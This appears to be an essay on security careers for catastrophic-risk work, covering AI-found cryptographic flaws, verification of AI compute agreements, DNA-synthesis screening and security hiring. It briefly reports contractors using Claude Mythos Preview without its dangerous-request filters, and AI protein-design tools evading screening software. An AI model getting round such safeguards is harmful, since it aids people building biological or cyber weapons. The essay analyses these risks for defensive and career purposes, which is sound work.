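
Schneier was talking about mistakes in programs, but in July 2026 Anthropic reported a flaw in the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was still under review as a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert scrutiny.

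Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in 60 hours, for about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher working with it was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography and mostly helped organise the project. The attack cuts the effective strength of HAWK's keys roughly in half. For a small version, HAWK-256, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would require doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, a day after the announcement.

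Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no one, and the review exists to find such weaknesses. A similar flaw in a scheme that banks and websites already used would be much worse than a bug in Firefox. A small patch might not fix it, and everyone who depended on the scheme would have to switch to another. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model finds such a flaw, and said that universities, governments and industry would have to help answer that question. This is the kind of strategic question that Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted security experts to study.

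People are also becoming the slow part of the process. Mythos Preview took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct.

The post was right that automated hacking would become important before AGI, though it has not transformed the world so far. Schneier's timing also looks good. Six and a half years after his forecast, machines can find flaws in almost any software, and the bad interim period has begun. The lasting gain for defenders is still a forecast, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

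The subject has also attracted many more people. Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, made rough estimates of how many people were contributing to each part of AI security, including 150 to 200 on securing critical infrastructure and 20 to 30 on ways to verify what data centres are doing. By the reasoning effective altruists use to compare careers, one more expert would probably add more to verification than to securing infrastructure, if the verification problem is solvable.

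### Cryptography for rivals

Suppose two governments agree to limit the size of their AI training runs. Neither will trust the other to comply, and neither will let foreign inspectors read its models and data, because that would reveal its secrets. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that cryptographic techniques, such as zero-knowledge proofs and secure multi-party computation, might let each side prove that it was keeping the agreement without revealing anything else.

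A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, identical except for colour, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million (1 in 2^20). After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

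Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from private numbers without showing them to each other. Suppose that three AI developers want to know how many chips they have in total. Developer A has 40,000, B has 70,000 and C has 25,000. Each splits its number into three random parts, some of them negative, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. In thousands, the parts might be:

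| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | True number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From A | 90 | −75 | 25 | 40 |
| From B | −20 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| From C | 60 | 10 | −45 | 25 |
| Sum | 130 | −10 | 15 | 135 |

Each developer adds up the parts it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 135,000, the correct total. As long as no two developers compare the parts they hold, none of them learns how many chips another has.

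But the calculation doesn't show whether the developers were honest. If B keeps 30,000 chips in a secret warehouse and enters 40,000 instead of 70,000, the calculation still runs correctly, but the total is 30,000 too low. Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar limit, since a proof about one model doesn't cover a second model that the developer hasn't mentioned.

### Splitting a model in two

The post cited one piece of research on these ideas, *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which concerns a slightly different problem. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, asked how two parties could jointly own a model so that neither could run or train it without the other's consent.

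Secure multi-party computation could do this in principle, and so could homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But Martic and colleagues put the extra computation for each multiplication at more than 24 times for secure multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. They ruled out both because training a large model takes an enormous number of multiplications.

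Their alternative was to give each party part of the model. Alice might hold the first layer of a neural network and Bob the rest. Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob sends back the information Alice needs to adjust her layer. This adds little computation but is much less secure than encryption, because Bob could try to train a replacement for the part he doesn't have.

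To see how hard that would be, the researchers trained image-recognition networks and game-playing agents, erased one layer at a time and measured how much training it took to restore the original performance. They divided this by the amount of training the original model needed. A score of 1 would mean that having most of the model saved Bob no training, while 0.1 would mean that he could complete it with a tenth of the original training. The type and position of the missing layer mattered more than its size, and game-playing agents were harder to complete than image-recognition networks. The scores are upper limits, since Bob might find a faster way to retrain the model than the researchers did.

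Model splitting might suit a joint project between rivals, but it would not show either of them what the other was doing on its own computers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found relatively little work on using model splitting for shared control.

### What can inspectors verify now?

Most recent work on verification concerns the computing power that AI needs, usually called compute. Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than an algorithm. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling compute, including these:

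| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | What a declared data centre contains | Ready now |
| Analysis of power and network use | Whether a group of chips is training AI | Ready if the operator cooperates |
| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research and development |
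| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval | Whether all parties agreed to a training run | Speculative |

The methods a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Software that analyses power and network use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari cites an estimate that counters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If governments reach an agreement before then, they will have to rely heavily on inspectors' visits.

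Location checks have progressed more quickly. They work because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second can't be on the other side of the world. According to Chaver, the idea went from a think tank's report to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the chipmaker Nvidia then developed it as a feature.

Proving an entire training run cryptographically is still far too slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single step in training VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. They propose proving the finished model's test score instead. The developer first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which hides them from the auditor but prevents the developer from changing them later. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this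 commitment. The developer then runs the model on the questions and proves its score without revealing the weights.

For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations that Liang and colleagues tested took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a model passes a safety test. The proof would not show how much compute the developer had used to train the model, or whether a more dangerous model existed elsewhere.

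Another approach is to record what goes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which an inspector stores time-stamped digital fingerprints of all the traffic. If the inspector later asks for evidence, the operator must show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints. This could reveal undeclared work inside the data centre, but the scheme does not try to find undeclared computers outside it.

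In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe those computers as the hardest part of the problem. They think inspectors could control a declared site, by cutting its power if necessary, and governments could track new chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. But an agreement must also cover the chips people already own. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

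The research group Epoch AI had located the facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it was looking for large sites and had traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. A government with more resources could do better. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out ordinary consumer chips and political resistance to inspections, so the task may be harder than they suggest.

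Cryptography is therefore most useful at sites that both sides know about, where the problem is already easiest. Finding other sites depends on satellites, sales records, informants and chip tracking. Some of this work can start before there is a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using remote inspections and location checks to enforce existing US export controls, which would show how well the methods work before an international agreement depends on them.

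## Why would biosecurity researchers need security experts?

Biosecurity researchers look for ways to prevent disease outbreaks, especially ones that people cause. Zabel and Muehlhauser worried that some of what these researchers write down would also help someone cause an outbreak. Such writing is an information hazard, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread.

### Notes that an attacker would want

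Zabel and Muehlhauser gave the example of someone studying how well the world can develop countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against different types of pathogen. The researcher notes the weak points so that somebody can fix them, but a weapons programme could use the same notes to choose a pathogen. Any attempt to predict what an attacker would do carries a similar risk.

They thought states were the most likely thieves. They believed some states were running bioweapons programmes, and feared these would expand as advances in synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) made weapons cheaper or more sophisticated. A think tank with ordinary office computers might therefore have to protect its files from an intelligence agency.

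Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded already felt unable to study important aspects of biosecurity because they feared leaks. The case for security experts is therefore different from the one in AI, where companies will build their models whether or not they can protect them. Careful biosecurity researchers hold back, so a security expert who made it safe to write things down would allow useful research that otherwise wouldn't happen.

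The claim covered only desk research, because laboratory work on dangerous organisms is riskier and also requires expertise in biosafety. It also excluded natural outbreaks, where information hazards matter little because there is no attacker to use the information. But Zabel and Muehlhauser believed that human-caused outbreaks, especially those caused by states, made up much of the risk of a global biological catastrophe.

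The premise about weapons programmes looks stronger than it did in 2019. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies have begun to state outright that active offensive programmes exist. The inference that such programmes would steal research is weaker, and the post gave no example of such a theft. A state with an established programme has its own scientists and may learn little from a think tank's notes. A terrorist group might learn more but would find it harder to break in. The most worrying thief would be good at hacking but new to biological weapons, such as a state just starting a programme.

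### Does secrecy buy enough time?

Schneier disagreed with much of this when Wiblin put it to him in October 2019. He used to hold an annual contest on his blog for the most frightening disaster plot, and readers begged him not to give terrorists ideas. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he said that ideas were very easy to get but hard to carry out, and that if defenders kept quiet about the dangers, only attackers would be thinking about them.

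Wiblin asked about a world-class synthetic biologist who had a new idea and wanted to keep others from noticing it for five or ten years. Schneier guessed that silence would delay them by two or three weeks, because somebody in another laboratory is always almost as good. He said that security experts laugh at "security by obscurity" because anything that is safe only while nobody thinks of it is not safe. When Wiblin suggested that biology might be different, Schneier replied that people would like that to be true, but that in his experience it would not work out that way.

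Schneier's experience was in computing, though, and earlier in the interview he had explained an important way it differs from engineering organisms. Programmers work by trial and error because a program that fails does no harm, and they can fix it and run it again. A mistake in an engineered organism might create a superbug. Schneier was talking about accidents by well-meaning scientists, but the difference also affects what happens after somebody publishes a weakness.

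When a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser, the company that makes it can fix it and send the update to users. Researchers commonly give the company a deadline, often about three months, and then publish the details so that other programmers can avoid the same mistake. Weaknesses in the human immune system can't be fixed this way. A new vaccine can take years to develop and produce, and some weaknesses may have no good remedy.

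Secrecy works best when it lasts longer than the repair takes. A few months is usually enough for software, but a biological weakness might have to stay secret for years. If Schneier's estimate of two or three weeks is right, secrecy would fail in biology even though the need for it is greater. Neither he nor Wiblin offered evidence for their figures. I expect rediscovery to be slower in biology than in computing, where huge numbers of people search for flaws and can test an idea on a laptop, but this is also a guess.

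Schneier's argument also applies better to ideas than to methods. If execution is the hard part, the information most worth protecting is the kind that makes execution easier. In 2016 scientists used mail-order DNA to reconstruct horsepox, a virus that may have been extinct and is harmless to humans. Their publication raised concern because it included the methodology, MIT News reported in 2018.

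### What cryptographers assume

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, had commented on the 2019 post before publication. In an interview excerpt that 80,000 Hours republished in 2025, he described a conflict between the cultures of biosecurity and cybersecurity. Cryptographers, he said, assume an adversary who is smarter and better resourced than they are, has future technology they can't imagine, and has already studied their defences. Biosecurity specialists were still struggling to get basic defences adopted, and few had considered what a capable adversary would do next.

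Esvelt was referring to the checks that companies make before they manufacture DNA. Anyone who can get the checking software and query it without limit can eventually learn what it misses. He thought designers should plan for this from the start, because preventing it takes technical advances that are hard to add later. After years of working with security experts, he rated his own security mindset at about the level of a three-year-old's.

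Schneier and Esvelt seem to draw opposite lessons from the same field, partly because they are talking about different things. Cryptographers normally publish their methods and keep only a key secret. Esvelt similarly wanted public software with a secret list of dangerous sequences. The comparison isn't exact, because the owner of a leaked key can replace it, while a dangerous virus stays dangerous after its name leaks.

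### Checking DNA orders in secret

Another reader of the 2019 post had suggested a more practical use for security skills. Scientists routinely order custom DNA from companies, and the reader wanted to secure these companies and automated laboratories against people trying to make dangerous organisms. An attacker might get a forbidden order past a company's checks or take control of the equipment. The reader thought the work would be partly political, because someone would have to persuade companies and officials, and expected that by default nobody would do it until something bad happened.

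That was too pessimistic about the checks, because many of the largest companies already belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both customers and orders. The MIT Media Lab also launched a project called SecureDNA in 2019, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026).

The system has to compare an order with a list of hazards without revealing either. Customers' orders may contain trade secrets, and the list would tell an attacker what to make or how to avoid detection. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Esvelt helped lead the project, and the team included Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Andrew Yao, three of the world's best-known cryptographers.

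SecureDNA's software cuts an order into short overlapping fragments, scrambles each one using a secret key, and compares the results with a list of hazards scrambled in the same way. Neither the DNA company nor the database holds the key. If the software used only a standard mathematical function, someone could reveal the list by scrambling vast numbers of possible fragments and looking for matches, because the fragments are so short.

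Suppose the number 7 represents a fragment. The company multiplies it by a random number, say 5, and sends the result, 35, to a key server. The server multiplies this by its secret key, 3, and returns 105. The company divides by its own 5 and gets 21, which is 7 multiplied by the key, although the server never received the 7. The company then sends 21 to the database, which holds a list of hazards transformed with the same key. The database reports whether there is a match. With numbers this simple, the company could find the key by dividing 21 by 7, so the real system uses operations that are impractical to reverse.

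The key server limits how many fragments anyone can process, which makes it impractical to discover the list by guessing. The system protects the key by splitting it among several servers. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can do the calculation together. The servers regularly change their shares, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them between changes. Scientists can add a newly discovered threat without revealing it to the servers, and no single person needs to know the whole list.

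Baum and colleagues tried the system on 67 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It would have refused about 0.4% of the sequences, and every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. They estimated that $50,000 of server hardware could check all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years. This is good evidence that the system is cheap and rarely bothers innocent customers, but the test did not measure how well the system would withstand a determined attacker.

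Sherman, Romanik Romano and other computer scientists later looked into that in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025). They did not break the cryptography, but they found weaknesses in how the system's components identify one another. One of these could have helped an attacker get around the limit on queries. They reported their findings privately, and a new version of the software fixed that problem. They knew of no earlier analysis of this kind for any DNA screening system, because previous work had dealt mainly with biosafety. The project had eminent cryptographers, but it still needed security engineers to check how its parts fitted together.

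SecureDNA's team also told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, in part because public documents already describe most known hazards. The main exception was the relatively few newly discovered hazards. This position accepts much of Schneier's argument. Sherman and colleagues still considered secrecy an important goal, and noted that a much simpler design would be enough without it.

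The largest remaining gap is that companies don't have to screen DNA orders at all. Security engineering can't close that gap, so the job is partly political. Baum and colleagues estimate that consortium members monitor about 80% of global DNA synthesis, all of it voluntarily. In the United States, a 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump ordered a stronger replacement in May 2025, but it had not appeared by March 2026, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 to make screening compulsory for private companies. The European Union is considering a similar law, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and could adopt it in 2027.

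### A flaw that took two weeks to fix and two years to publish

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found a weakness in the screening software that DNA companies used. The software looked for similarity to known hazards, but AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a toxic protein so that it no longer resembled one and might still be toxic. Horvitz and Wittmann told two large DNA companies and a few officials, and formed a response team modelled on those that handle serious software flaws.

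The first repair was as fast as one would hope for in software: Wittmann told Microsoft Research's podcast that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The team then tested the repair on 72 dangerous proteins to make sure it worked for more than one, and told the rest of the consortium in July 2024. Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years.

Some experts told the team that a biological catastrophe would be so bad that such information should never be shared. Others said that nobody could build defences without it. The journal *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025). Horvitz wasn't surprised, since he was trying to stop the wrong people from reproducing it.

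*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) appeared in *Science* without its most sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, controls access to that material in three tiers: the rewritten sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the computer code. Applicants must give a reason for wanting access, and either show an affiliation with a recognised institution or explain why they don't have one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down. *Science* had never used such a system before.

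Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS told the podcast that the team considered whether publishing each item would help an attacker beyond what was already available. As a result, they published more than they had in a cautious December 2024 draft. People who had committed to responsible protein design told her that the paper convinced them more than earlier warnings because it contained real data. Secrecy therefore had a drawback, as Schneier said it would, because it made the danger harder to demonstrate.

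The episode doesn't settle the dispute. The team kept the details within a small circle for more than a year and chose when to reveal them, a much longer delay than Schneier's two or three weeks. But the design tools were open to everyone, and someone else may have noticed the weakness and said nothing. The case was also unusually favourable because the defence was software that companies could update.

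In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether the patched software could still recognise rewritten proteins when an order contained only pieces of them. Two of the four systems recognised them reliably without further changes, even from short pieces, and newer versions of the other two improved. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may not be able to produce proteins that both work and escape the patched software. That could change as the tools improve, and software that predicts what an unfamiliar protein does is not ready for use. Wittmann and colleagues again left their sensitive data with IBBIS.

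OpenAI and Anthropic similarly restrict some biological AI tools to trusted users, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. Someone has to secure whatever these schemes restrict. An archive like the one at IBBIS puts hazardous findings in one place, so it needs the kind of protection Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind.

### Where are the jobs?

Security specialists contributed to biosecurity after 2019. The Foresight Institute describes SecureDNA's developers as academic biotechnologists, cryptographers and information security specialists. But the cryptographers included Rivest, Shamir and Yao, who were eminent long before the project began, so their involvement is little evidence of whether a newcomer should retrain. Dedicated security posts at biosecurity organisations are hard to find. 80,000 Hours had 91 information security jobs on its board in March 2025, but it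 did not say how many, if any, were in biosecurity.

The charity's 2026 review, *AI security*, covers only AI. It mentions biology as something a terrorist might use a model for, and the employers it recommends are mostly AI companies, government AI institutes, think tanks and AI safety groups. This focus is roughly consistent with the 2019 post, in which Zabel and Muehlhauser thought most of the existing demand was in AI.

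Money probably explains much of the difference. AI companies can afford whole security teams to protect products worth billions, while biosecurity specialists, according to the post, would probably work more with academics and think tanks. Secrecy may also hide some of the demand, because an organisation that advertises for someone to guard dangerous findings reveals to potential thieves that it has them.

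Some of the biological risk has also moved to AI companies, because their models can now help with biology. The contractors who got into Claude Mythos Preview could use it without the filters on dangerous requests. Someone who wants to use security skills to help prevent pandemics might now do so at an AI company, but that wouldn't protect a small research group that keeps hazardous notes on its own computers. Open Philanthropy originally planned to hire one expert to help several grantees, which would suit such groups better than expecting each to employ its own.

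## Would the ordinary job market have filled the gap?

Open Philanthropy planned to share one security expert among several grantees, but by June 2019 it had been looking for that expert for 16 months. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected other organisations working on catastrophic risk to have the same trouble. Security staff may have been scarce everywhere, in which case higher pay would gradually draw more people into the profession. Alternatively, there may have been plenty of security staff, but very few who understood catastrophic risks or wanted an unusual job protecting the people who studied them. Higher pay would help less in that case, because hardly anyone would train for a handful of posts.

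### How many security jobs were empty?

In the October 2019 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Schneier said that security had far more jobs than people to fill them, at all levels. He said the United States alone had "hundreds of thousands of unfilled jobs", and that companies were hiring people with general skills and training them on the job.

He didn't say where the number came from, but it resembles figures from CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map*, a NIST-funded online tool that counts job listings. NIST's *New Data Show Demand for Cybersecurity Professionals Accelerating* reported that US employers posted about 314,000 openings for security workers in the year to August 2018. Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) reported that the annual count had more than doubled by mid-2023. It then fell and partly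 recovered, according to NIST's *New CyberSeek Updates Reveal 57,000 Increase in Cybersecurity Job Openings* (2025).

Employers fill many of the jobs they advertise during a year, so a count of the year's adverts overstates the number of unfilled jobs. NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), a study for the US National Science Foundation, lists CyberSeek's total of 570,000 openings for the year to August 2023 under "unfilled positions". Its own estimate of the jobs open on commercial sites at one time was 14,000 to 55,000. Both numbers could be right, because if each advert stayed up for a month, 570,000 adverts a year would mean about 47,500 on any given day, or one for every 25 people in the profession. Employers in such a market have to compete for staff, but the shortage is much milder than Schneier's phrase suggests.

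CyberSeek also publishes a ratio of supply to demand, which compares existing workers with all the jobs employers want done, including those already filled. In 2023 Lightcast described it as 69 workers for every 100 openings. That can't be literally true, since the same announcement counted 1.1 million workers and 663,434 postings. A later version of CyberSeek put the ratio at 83%.

The other well-known estimate came from ISC2, a membership organisation for security professionals. It asked people in the field how many staff their organisations needed to be properly secure, and subtracted the number already working. In 2024 it estimated that the world needed 10.2 million security workers, up from 9.5 million the year before, and that the gap had grown by 19%. ASIS International, another professional body, noted that, according to LinkedIn data, new security job postings fell in many countries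 over the same period, including the United States.

The two trends are compatible, because a manager who wants three more colleagues adds three to ISC2's gap even if the employer does not intend to pay for them. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people, a third said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately, 39% reported hiring freezes and 24% reported layoffs. ISC2 left out its estimate of the gap that year because respondents now thought missing skills mattered more than missing people. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reached the same conclusion from a survey of about 1,000 people, in which 60% of respondents' organisations said their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells security training, so it has a commercial interest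 in that conclusion.

NCSES suggested that the US might not lack new security workers at all, and that the problem was unclear routes into the profession and poor information about which skills employers needed. The number of degrees and certificates awarded in computer security had grown by 271% in a decade. NCSES still expected the number of security jobs to grow by 10% to 31% over ten years, compared with 3% for all jobs. Its estimate of the US security workforce ranged from 164,000 to 3,492,000, depending largely on whether it included one occupation or nine, because there is no agreed definition of a security worker.

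More recent figures point to weaker demand. CyberSN, a recruitment company, found 26.4% fewer US postings in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025 (*Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September*, 2026). In *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, Coker (2026) reported an especially large drop in leadership posts.

| Period | US security job postings | Reported by |
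|---|---:|---|
| September 2017 to August 2018 | 313,735 | NIST |
| 12 months to mid-2023 | 663,434 | Lightcast |
| 12 months to mid-2025 | 514,359 | NIST |
| January to September 2025 | 320,210 | CyberSN |
| January to September 2026 | 235,786 | CyberSN |

The first three rows use CyberSeek's method and the last two use CyberSN's, which gives much lower totals, so comparisons are mainly useful within each series. These suggest that demand for security staff was strong and rising when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote, and that an ordinary employer faces less competition for them in 2026. But totals for the whole profession are weak evidence about a job that perhaps a few dozen people in the world could do well.

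### Open Philanthropy's search

Zabel and Muehlhauser partly blamed the general job market for the gap. Senior security professionals and candidates for the job kept telling them that it was a "seller's market", in which a talented expert could earn a six- or seven-figure salary managing a large team on an interesting project.

Most of their other reasons would have applied even if security experts had been plentiful. A job at a philanthropic funder brought less prestige in the field than one at a large technology company, and did less for a person's later career. It didn't match a familiar title such as security analyst or chief information security officer, which put off candidates who disliked risk. Open Philanthropy knew few people in the field and had trouble judging the ones it met. Whoever it hired would learn where its own and its grantees' defences were weak, so a bad hire could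 do more harm than leaving the job unfilled. Grantees with misgivings might also feel unable to turn away someone their donor had sent.

A larger salary might have made up for the lost prestige, but it would not have helped Open Philanthropy tell good candidates from bad ones or made its grantees any freer to refuse.

Karnofsky later described the search in an interview that 80,000 Hours republished in 2025, saying he had "never seen such a hiring nightmare". When he asked one security professional to look out for possible candidates, the person laughed and said that everyone asked that, and that all the good people already had exciting jobs that paid a huge amount and barely required them to work. Karnofsky said the conversation was fairly typical of the search. His account and the post's explanation concern the same employer, so they count as only one case.

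The reader who commented that hiring security consultants was no harder than other hiring was thinking of tasks a client can specify exactly, such as encrypting a company's cloud servers, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted someone to work out what needed doing. Zabel and Muehlhauser replied that they had also tried a few consultants and that this had not met their needs. Price was probably not the main obstacle. At the reader's figure of $200 an hour, a full-time consultant would cost about $400,000 a year, which is within the range Zabel and Muehlhauser gave for top security staff.

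Some evidence suggests that other employers had similar trouble. 80,000 Hours heard complaints about hiring from AI companies before its 2023 endorsement, and it also found that many organisations wanted staff who cared about reducing the risk of catastrophe. This preference may have caused part of the difficulty. An employer that insists on both security experience and concern about catastrophe has far fewer people to choose from than one that will accept either, and could end its shortage by relaxing its requirements. Whether it should depends on how much better the motivated candidates are.

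### Why not simply pay more?

Karnofsky said the objection he heard most often to promoting security careers was that leading AI companies could just hire the best people. Philanthropists may struggle to compete with Google, but these companies have a great deal of money. On this view, there is little reason for anyone to retrain in security, because it is an established profession with many experts, whereas research on making AI systems do what people intend is an unusual field that may need unusual recruits.

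He first said that anyone who had tried to hire security staff would know how hard it was. He conceded that AI might one day matter so much that the companies could hire all the best people and would make security a priority, but he thought they were "not even close" at the time. Even then, he argued, a company could not get good security quickly, because security can't be added to a finished organisation. The company has to build its habits and procedures around security for years before it needs the protection.

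By November 2026, part of what he had conceded was happening. Ma reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work (catching spies and dishonest insiders) so far that year, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's hires had risen from nine to 22 in a year, and the chipmaker Nvidia had hired 16. The counts, published by Reuters, come from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. They cover only one branch of security, but Anthropic and OpenAI together had more than doubled their hiring in it, from 23 people to 55.

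Many of the recruits come from the agencies that know most about espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of its corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff, Constantin reports, citing the Financial Times. The companies have also sought advice from former senior officials. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA and the NSA's former head of cybersecurity.

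Most of these counterintelligence jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to Ma. Pay seems to have risen quickly, judging by OpenAI's adverts. In early 2024 it offered an insider-risk investigator between $140,000 and $275,000. In 2026 it offered a senior global security investigator between $230,400 and $500,000 before shares and bonuses, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Some of the increase pays for seniority, because the newer job requires at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, while the older advert asked for three years' experience.

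This is good evidence for the objection. Once the companies wanted counterintelligence staff badly enough, they found dozens in a year among people who had spent their careers in government and had no connection to effective altruism. Someone who retrained after reading the 2019 post would now have about seven years' experience at most, which is less than OpenAI's advert requires. Zabel and Muehlhauser had suggested training at the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ, so a reader who followed that advice might be well placed, but most of the new recruits chose those agencies for other reasons.

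Higher pay has not ended the competition for experienced people. Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who now runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that AI companies had "snapped up a lot of security talent" and that demand still exceeded the supply of people with relevant experience. Consultants like Falkenberg benefit when companies believe this, but the reasoning is sound. Higher pay can move an FBI veteran to OpenAI in a few weeks, while producing another takes many years. In the meantime, each such hire takes an experienced person from another employer, which may be a government agency that also protects AI companies.

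Karnofsky's point about timing has also held up fairly well. Hiring accelerated in 2025 and 2026, when outside estimates put the leading companies at only around SL3 on RAND's scale. Had they hired as eagerly in 2020, they might be better protected now. Neuberger's view that the companies could do much more makes it less clear that a lack of candidates held them back.

Schneier described the general problem in his 2019 interview, in a passage that 80,000 Hours reprinted. He said his security problems were more economic than technical, because the technology existed but companies did not find it worthwhile to use. If a stolen AI model contributed to a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that lost it, so the company has reason to spend less on protection than everyone else would like. This kind of shortage doesn't show up as unfilled jobs, because the company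 never creates the jobs. More applicants do little to help unless they can persuade the company to hire more people than it had planned.

### What one more applicant adds

Effective altruists use the idea of replaceability to judge how much of a job's value a particular person can take credit for. Let V be the value of the work a newcomer does in a job. Let q be the probability that someone else would have done the job if the newcomer had not, and d the fraction of V that would have been lost with this other person in the post. The newcomer then adds the whole of V if the job would have stayed empty, and only dV if it would not:

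expected value added = V[(1 − q) + qd]

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the newcomer is slightly better than the likely alternative (d = 0.1). If the employer would very probably have found someone else (q = 0.8), the newcomer adds 0.2V + 0.08V, or 0.28V. If the job would probably have stayed empty (q = 0.2), the newcomer adds 0.8V + 0.02V, or 0.82V, nearly three times as much.

| Newcomer's advantage | Job hard to fill (q = 0.2) | Even chance (q = 0.5) | Job easy to fill (q = 0.8) |
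|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (d = 0) | 0.80V | 0.50V | 0.20V |
| Slight (d = 0.1) | 0.82V | 0.55V | 0.28V |
| Large (d = 0.5) | 0.90V | 0.75V | 0.60V |

In the column for jobs that are hard to fill, the newcomer's special qualities hardly matter, because almost any competent person would do. They matter much more in the column for jobs that are easy to fill, where a large advantage triples the value added, from 0.20V to 0.60V. The 2019 argument was that the jobs would be hard to fill and that motivated people might do them better. If one claim is wrong, the other can partly make up for it. Now that AI companies can recruit from intelligence agencies, the case for joining an AI company depends much more on whether motivated people would do the job better.

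A newcomer can also do harm. d is negative when the other person would have been better. In an easily filled job (q = 0.8), the newcomer adds nothing if d is −0.25 and leaves the employer worse off if d is lower. Employers try to avoid this by choosing the best candidate. But Open Philanthropy admitted that it found security experts hard to judge, and such an employer might well prefer a familiar sort of person to a more capable stranger.

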